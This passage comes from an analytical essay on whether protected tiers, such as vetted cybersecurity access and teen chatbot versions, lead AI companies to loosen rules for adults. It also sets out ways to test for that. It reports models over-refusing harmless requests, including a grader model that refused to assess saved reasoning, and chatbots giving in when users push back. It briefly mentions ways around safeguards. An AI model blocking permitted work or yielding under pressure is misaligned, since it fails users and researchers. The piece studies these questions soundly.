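| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad cybersecurity filters and almost all biology requests blocked | Starting point | To release the model quickly and safely |
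| 30 June | New filter blocks a reported way around the safeguards, and more harmless coding requests | Tighter | The report, which had led to US export controls |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology requests go to an older model | Looser | Too many harmless requests blocked |
| Early September | Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws; about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | Looser | Customer feedback, more precise filters and the value of defensive work |

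The tightening in June had little to do with vetted access. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. As with a single rule for adults and children, the restriction reached everyone because the company couldn't separate the group it was meant for.

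The August change to the biology classifier was mainly a correction. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin, so it blocked some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it to recognise more harmless requests, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called this loosening, and in one sense it was, because a safety margin also catches some harmful requests that look innocent. But Anthropic kept the restriction on professional biology and said the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests.

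The September change is better evidence that looser behaviour spreads. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 2 September. Anthropic now let all its users look for software flaws, one of the main tasks it had given its selected partners in April. It still redirected requests to break into systems, write code that exploits a flaw, or search for flaws in finished programs without their source code.

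Anthropic presented this as greater accuracy. It wrote that its new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" (harmless requests blocked by mistake), partly because Fable could now look for flaws. But in June, Anthropic had listed finding flaws among the ambiguous requests its classifiers were meant to block, so blocking those requests became a mistake only when Anthropic changed the rule.

Suppose the old filters intervened 100 times, including 30 times because someone was looking for flaws. Allowing that work removes 30 interventions without making the filter more accurate. Avoiding only 30 other mistakes would then bring the reduction to 60%. Anthropic gave only the combined figure, so readers can't tell how much of the reduction came from better detection and how much from a looser rule. OpenAI's safety scores have the same weakness.

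### Did vetted access cause the change?

Anthropic probably would have loosened these safeguards even if nobody had received special access, because the filters were stricter than it intended to keep them. On launch day, the company wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that it was working to reduce this as quickly as it could.

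Anthropic had already allowed the same work on Opus 5, another general model. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports that Opus 5 could search source code for flaws and that Anthropic expected its filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 came out before Fable 5.1, so the September change extended to Fable what Anthropic already allowed on a less capable model that anyone could use.

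Competition may have mattered too. After the Amazon report, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws it described. A restriction achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic tested only those flaws, and a stronger model might find others that weaker ones miss. Allowing Fable to search for flaws therefore added some risk, even though it still would not write the code to exploit them.

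Vetted access could have contributed in a less direct way, because companies learn from approved users which requests are common in legitimate work and can use that knowledge to relax a filter for everyone. OpenAI says it expects to change both its safeguards and the access programme based on what it learns from early participants. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the September change, but it did cite customers' complaints, and some of those customers may also have used the looser version.

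If that happened, it would not necessarily be compensating loosening. A company that drops a restriction after learning it was unnecessary is correcting an error, just as it would if it had learned this from ordinary testing. It would be compensating loosening if the company relaxed Fable's rules because it assumed the dangerous work now took place only in Mythos. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests it reasoned this way, and its decision to keep blocking the most dangerous cybersecurity tasks on Fable is evidence that it didn't.

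### More people get the looser version

Vetted access has become much less exclusive. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations in April 2026 and later added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. By October, individual researchers could apply for Defense Access, which included Anthropic's most capable models. The general product can stay just as strict while a growing share of people use looser versions, so anyone who studied only Fable's filters would miss this change.

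If a business on Anthropic's Team plan qualifies for Defense Access, all of its users get the looser safeguards, including those who do no security work, because the plan has no way to limit access to the security staff. Larger customers can restrict access to particular roles, and Anthropic advises them to do so.

Other businesses use Mythos through products that limit what they can ask it to do. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Enterprise customers could use the model in Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. It also announced plans to build Mythos into other companies' security products.

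Approved businesses need Anthropic's permission to use the looser version for their own customers. They can apply to use it on a customer's behalf, or to build it into a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Applications for products that let customers write their own prompts are "not yet available". If Anthropic opens that option, whether the looser version stays limited to vetted users will depend partly on how carefully these businesses choose their customers.

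## What evidence would show that a protected tier caused looser rules

The evidence from these cases has several gaps, including Anthropic's combined figure for its September change. Proving compensating loosening requires showing that the adult rules became looser, that the protected tier was the cause, and that a company serving only adults would have kept them stricter. Most of the available evidence shows only whether the rules changed.

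The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Would count for compensating loosening | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Protections that adults need weaken soon after the tier arrives, with no earlier trend | The loosening began before the company planned the tier |
| Stated reasons | The company cites the tier when it relaxes a rule that never existed for children's sake | It gives another reason, and that reason fits the change |
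| Dated policy texts | A revision after the launch removes protections for adults in distress | Revisions relax only rules that existed for children |
| Repeated tests with fixed prompts and an outside grader | Adults get more harmful answers on subjects where age is irrelevant, and a similar company without a tier shows no such change | Adults get different answers only on age-sensitive subjects, or only harmless requests succeed more often |
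| Staggered rollouts | Adult answers loosen in each place when the tier arrives there, even on subjects where age is irrelevant | Adults in places without the tier get the same change (weak evidence if the company sets one rule worldwide) |
| Internal documents | Staff choose a looser rule than they would have wanted for adults alone, and give the tier as the reason | A plan from before the tier already contains the same adult rule |

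### Dates, reasons and policy texts

The order of events can rule out a cause more easily than it can prove one. OpenAI relaxed its written rule on sexual content in February 2025, long before it launched a teen version, so the launch can't have prompted that change. But a company might loosen its adult rules because it expects to have a teen version next year. The relevant date is therefore when the company decided to build the tier, which outsiders rarely know.

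Stated reasons are slightly better evidence because they connect the two decisions. But companies choose reasons that sound good, so an embarrassing reason is more believable than a flattering one. If OpenAI said it had relaxed its checks on adults in distress because teenagers now had their own version, there would be little reason to doubt the admission, since it could hurt the company in court. OpenAI's remark about treating adults like adults is weaker evidence because it carried no such risk.

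Dated policy texts show what a company changed in writing. To use them as a test, a researcher should sort the old rules by whom they protect before checking which ones the company relaxed, because someone who sorts them afterwards can describe almost any relaxed rule as one that existed only for children. Researchers can already do this with OpenAI's dated versions of the Model Spec and ConductAtlas's records of other companies' terms.

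These archives have gaps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a dated log of changes to the product, skips from 14 August 2026 to 20 August without mentioning ChatGPT for Teens, which launched on the 18th. Because the log omitted a launch that OpenAI announced publicly, a missing entry is poor evidence that a filter or default stayed the same.

### Asking the same questions again and again

Repeated tests can catch changes that a company never announces. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that runs such tests. Every two weeks, it prompts several models to repeat fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and records the refusals. Because the text never changes, any change in refusals comes from the model, its filters or chance.

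The system detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, but only two pages accounted for the increase.

A test like this can give misleading results because a model's responses vary by chance. GPT-4.1 did not refuse a page on anti-abortion movements in Dai and colleagues' regular tests, but when they submitted the same page another 100 times, it refused 75 times. A tester who asks each question once may therefore mistake random variation for a new policy.

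AI Watchman could not show whether teen versions led to looser rules for adults, because it tests models through the interface that software developers use, which has no adult or teenage accounts. Dai and colleagues approximate ChatGPT by combining a model's refusals with those of a separate OpenAI filter. If OpenAI loosened a rule only for adult ChatGPT accounts, this method would miss it.

Single questions are also a poor test of how a chatbot treats someone in distress. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, each up to 20 exchanges long. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 22 safety criteria. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time with no special instructions and 24.9% when a prompt stated that the user was 13 to 17 and asked for extra care. Without that prompt, failure rates on mental health diagnosis,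 medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back. A test that stopped after one answer would not detect that a chatbot had become more likely to give in to this kind of pressure.

The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether any chatbot has become looser. But Mock and colleagues published their criteria, prompts and methods, so another team could run a similar test on each new model and add adult characters. Mock and colleagues had to write their own teen prompt, based largely on OpenAI's published principles, because many companies keep theirs secret.

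Long-running tests also need a stable grader. Mock and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, which matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of the judgements where they had one. Most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all, which is easier than judging the answer. When the team later asked the same model to assess the chatbots' saved reasoning, it refused, and they switched to the older Sonnet 5. If testers have to change graders halfway through a two-year study, they should regrade the old answers too, because a stricter grader could make a chatbot seem looser when it hasn't changed.

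A test can also compare the answers given to adults and teenagers, but a gap between them does not by itself show that the adult rules loosened. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice six models gave to invented users who wanted to stop smoking. It argues that some differences by age are correct, because prescription drugs for quitting are not recommended for minors. A short instruction made the answers more alike in all six models, but Grok 4.3's answers then contained fewer facts overall. The gap between teen and adult versions of a product can likewise shrink because either one changed, so testers should report results for each.

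Testers who use real ChatGPT accounts need to verify the age on the adult ones, because OpenAI then stops running age prediction on them. Otherwise, OpenAI might move an account to the teen version during the study, and ChatGPT would seem to have become stricter with adults. Testers should also check that "Reduce sensitive content", a setting adults can turn on themselves, is off.

### A worked comparison of two companies

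Even a perfect record of one chatbot's answers can't show what would have happened without a teen version. *Difference-in-differences* estimates this by comparing the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period.

Suppose one company adds a teen version of its chatbot and a similar company does not. Testers send both chatbots the same prompts from adult accounts before and after the teen version launches. Some prompts are age-sensitive, such as requests for gory fiction. For others, such as requests for help with tax fraud, a company would apply the same rule to a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old. The table shows how often the chatbots refuse, using invented numbers.

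| Prompts | Company with a teen version | Company without one | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-sensitive | 40% to 25% (−15 points) | 40% to 37% (−3 points) | −12 points |
| Age irrelevant | 30% to 26% (−4 points) | 30% to 29% (−1 point) | −3 points |

The company without a teen version shows roughly what would have happened anyway, for instance because models were getting better at recognising harmless requests. Subtracting that company's changes leaves a fall of 12 points on age-sensitive prompts and 3 points on the others.

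The separation effect can explain the 12-point change on gore, because protecting children was part of the reason for being strict about it. It can't explain the 3-point change on tax fraud, because that rule was never meant to protect children, so giving them their own version is no reason to relax it.

The 3 points could be compensating loosening, but they could have another cause, such as a better model the company released in the same month. The 12 points might also include some compensating loosening. If a company with only adult users would have cut its refusals by 8 points, the other 4 would be compensating loosening. A chatbot that was always meant for adults, such as Anthropic's, is a rough benchmark for what such a company would do, although its rules also reflect its maker's view of risk.

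A researcher with no second company to study might use the age-irrelevant prompts as the only control. Subtracting the 4-point fall from the 15-point fall gives 11 points. This assumes that the teen version had no effect on the age-irrelevant prompts. If it led the company to loosen its rules on everything, those 4 points include some of the loosening the researcher is trying to measure, and the subtraction removes it. If refusals had fallen by 15 points on both kinds of prompt, the method would give an effect of zero, even though the company had loosened its rules on both.

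Testers should add a third set of prompts, from adults in distress. Age affects how a chatbot should answer these, but adults need protection too. If harmful answers to these prompts increased relative to the other company's, the separation effect would be a weak justification.

If testers wrote new prompts each time, they would need about 240 prompts per company on each date for the 12-point difference to pass a standard significance test, and about 3,500 for the 3-point difference. Reusing the same prompts usually reduces these numbers. Even with enough prompts, the comparison involves only two companies, each with its own reasons for changing its rules. Testers can partly address this by measuring both chatbots for months beforehand. If the gap between them often moves by 3 points when neither company has launched anything, a 3-point change after a launch is weak evidence that the launch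 caused it.

### Fewer refusals can mean fewer mistakes

Suppose a test has 50 harmless prompts and 50 harmful ones, and a chatbot refuses 15 of the harmless ones and 25 of the harmful ones, for a refusal rate of 40%. An update could lower that rate to 25% by making the chatbot answer every harmless prompt while still refusing 25 harmful ones, which would be a pure improvement. The rate would also fall to 25% if the chatbot still refused 15 harmless prompts but only 10 harmful ones, so that it answered 40 harmful prompts instead of 25.

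Testers need to count both the inappropriate answers a product gives and the harmless requests it blocks. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a ChatGPT account set up for a child. The current product gave fewer inappropriate answers than older models, but it also often blocked harmless schoolwork, such as anatomy homework and historical analysis that quoted slurs. The prompts came from an AI model instead of real children, and another OpenAI model did most of the grading, so the study is more useful for its method than for its measurements.

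AI Watchman's figures show that a raw refusal rate can mislead. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, but almost the entire fall may have had nothing to do with safety rules. The length of the text was the stated reason for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was always the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated longer articles on other occasions. They also found that models sometimes returned altered or shortened text without explicitly refusing, which the published rates do not count.

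### Places and plans without the teen version

If a company introduces a teen version in one country before another, researchers can compare the rules for adults in the two countries on the same day. This rules out many other explanations for looser rules, such as a new model released everywhere at once.

The staggered rollout of ChatGPT for Teens offered a short opportunity to test the regular version before the teen version arrived. Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* says OpenAI expected to finish the global rollout within two weeks of 18 August 2026. Pickr's *ChatGPT builds a safer “teen” mode* gives 8 September as the date for Australia, three weeks after the launch. For TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox*, a writer whose region did not yet have the teen version asked the regular one questions a teenager might ask. Doing the same with hundreds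 of prompts in several countries would have given researchers a useful baseline.

If adult rules loosened more in countries with a teen version than in countries without one, that would be strong evidence that the teen version mattered, but finding no difference would prove little. OpenAI has one Model Spec for the whole world. If it relaxed a rule for all adults because American teenagers had moved to their own version, Australians would get the looser rule on the same day as Americans. Comparing the two countries would show no effect, even though the teen version had caused the change.

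Researchers could also compare subscription plans. OpenAI offers the teen version only on free and paid personal plans, according to its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, so adults on Business plans could serve as a comparison group. Plus subscribers would be a better match for them than free users, because since October 2026 Plus and Business have had the same standard chat model while free users have had a smaller one. If adults on Plus started getting looser answers than adults on Business, the difference would probably come from OpenAI's rules or filters, not the model. But a company might keep its business product stricter simply because employers want that.

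OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that ChatGPT removes the teen protections when it identifies an account holder as 18 or older, after about a week's notice. A tester could also compare the teen and adult versions by sending the same prompts from one account just before and after this switch, with the same chat history and usually the same model. That would measure the gap very precisely. To find out whether the adult version is getting looser, testers would have to repeat the test with new accounts over many months.

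### What the lawsuits and the FTC could reveal

Internal documents are the strongest evidence because they can show what rules a company would have chosen for adults without a protected tier. Suppose OpenAI's staff had drafted adult rules before they planned the teen version. If the final rules were looser than the draft, and staff gave the teen version as the reason in a memo, that would be strong evidence that the teen version led to looser adult rules. If the final rules matched the draft, the teen version probably made little difference.

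Lawsuits may reveal such documents, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant records from the other. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated their cases and use the same lawyers, but filed separately. The eight courts may differ on which documents to make public.

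The suits are relevant because they concern adults as well as teenagers. The states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Because the states want new safeguards, their lawyers have reason to ask which ones OpenAI considered, which it gave only to teenagers, and why.

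OpenAI responded by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. That is a reasonable answer to the claims about teenagers but not to those about adults. The response suggests that a company under pressure over its whole product may point to the protected tier, but it isn't evidence that the tier led OpenAI to loosen any rules.

The states' lawyers don't need to prove that a protected tier led OpenAI to loosen its rules for everyone else, since they can win by showing that the company misled people about safety. The suits could also settle before much becomes public. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

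The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may collect similar records. It demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the state suits, Axios first reported (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make executives testify about their products.

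The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be mainly about rules for adults. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links it to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC's 2025 inquiry into chatbots and young people is more relevant. Still, the records on safeguards might show when and why OpenAI changed a filter, and marketing drafts might show whether it planned to promote adult freedom and teen safety together. The FTC usually keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case or publishes a report.

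Any documents that become public will need careful reading, since lawyers quote the most damaging lines and one employee's message is not company policy. A lack of damaging documents would not prove much either, because staff who expect lawsuits may avoid putting their reasons in writing.

### What companies would need to publish

Before launching a protected tier, a company could publish the rules it would choose if all its users were adults. This would be the most useful thing it could publish, because outsiders could compare later adult rules with that statement instead of guessing. The company could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why. It might write a very loose statement so that it could loosen its rules later, but critics could object to the statement before any rule changed.

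When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it promised to "measure and publish what we are learning", and it now reports safety scores for teenagers. For its adult scores to help show whether the teen version led to looser rules for adults, it would also have to grade each new model against the policy from before the teen launch, because a score based on the current policy can hide a looser rule. It should report refusals of harmless requests separately from harmful answers.

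A fuller change log would also help. It should record changes to filters, defaults, permissions and enforcement as well as to the published rules, with a date and a reason for each. Companies could avoid changing adult rules in the same month they release a new model or a teen version, so that testers can tell the effects apart.

Companies would also need to publish how well they sort users by age. TNW's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* noted at launch that nobody knew how many under-18s the system catches or how many get back out of the teen version. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how strict the adult version needs to be for the children still using it.

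Some of this information, such as the exact point at which a filter intervenes, would help people get around the safeguards, so a company has good reason not to publish it. The company could instead give these details to an independent auditor, along with access to the adult and teen versions of withdrawn models. The auditor could then test those models with new prompts.
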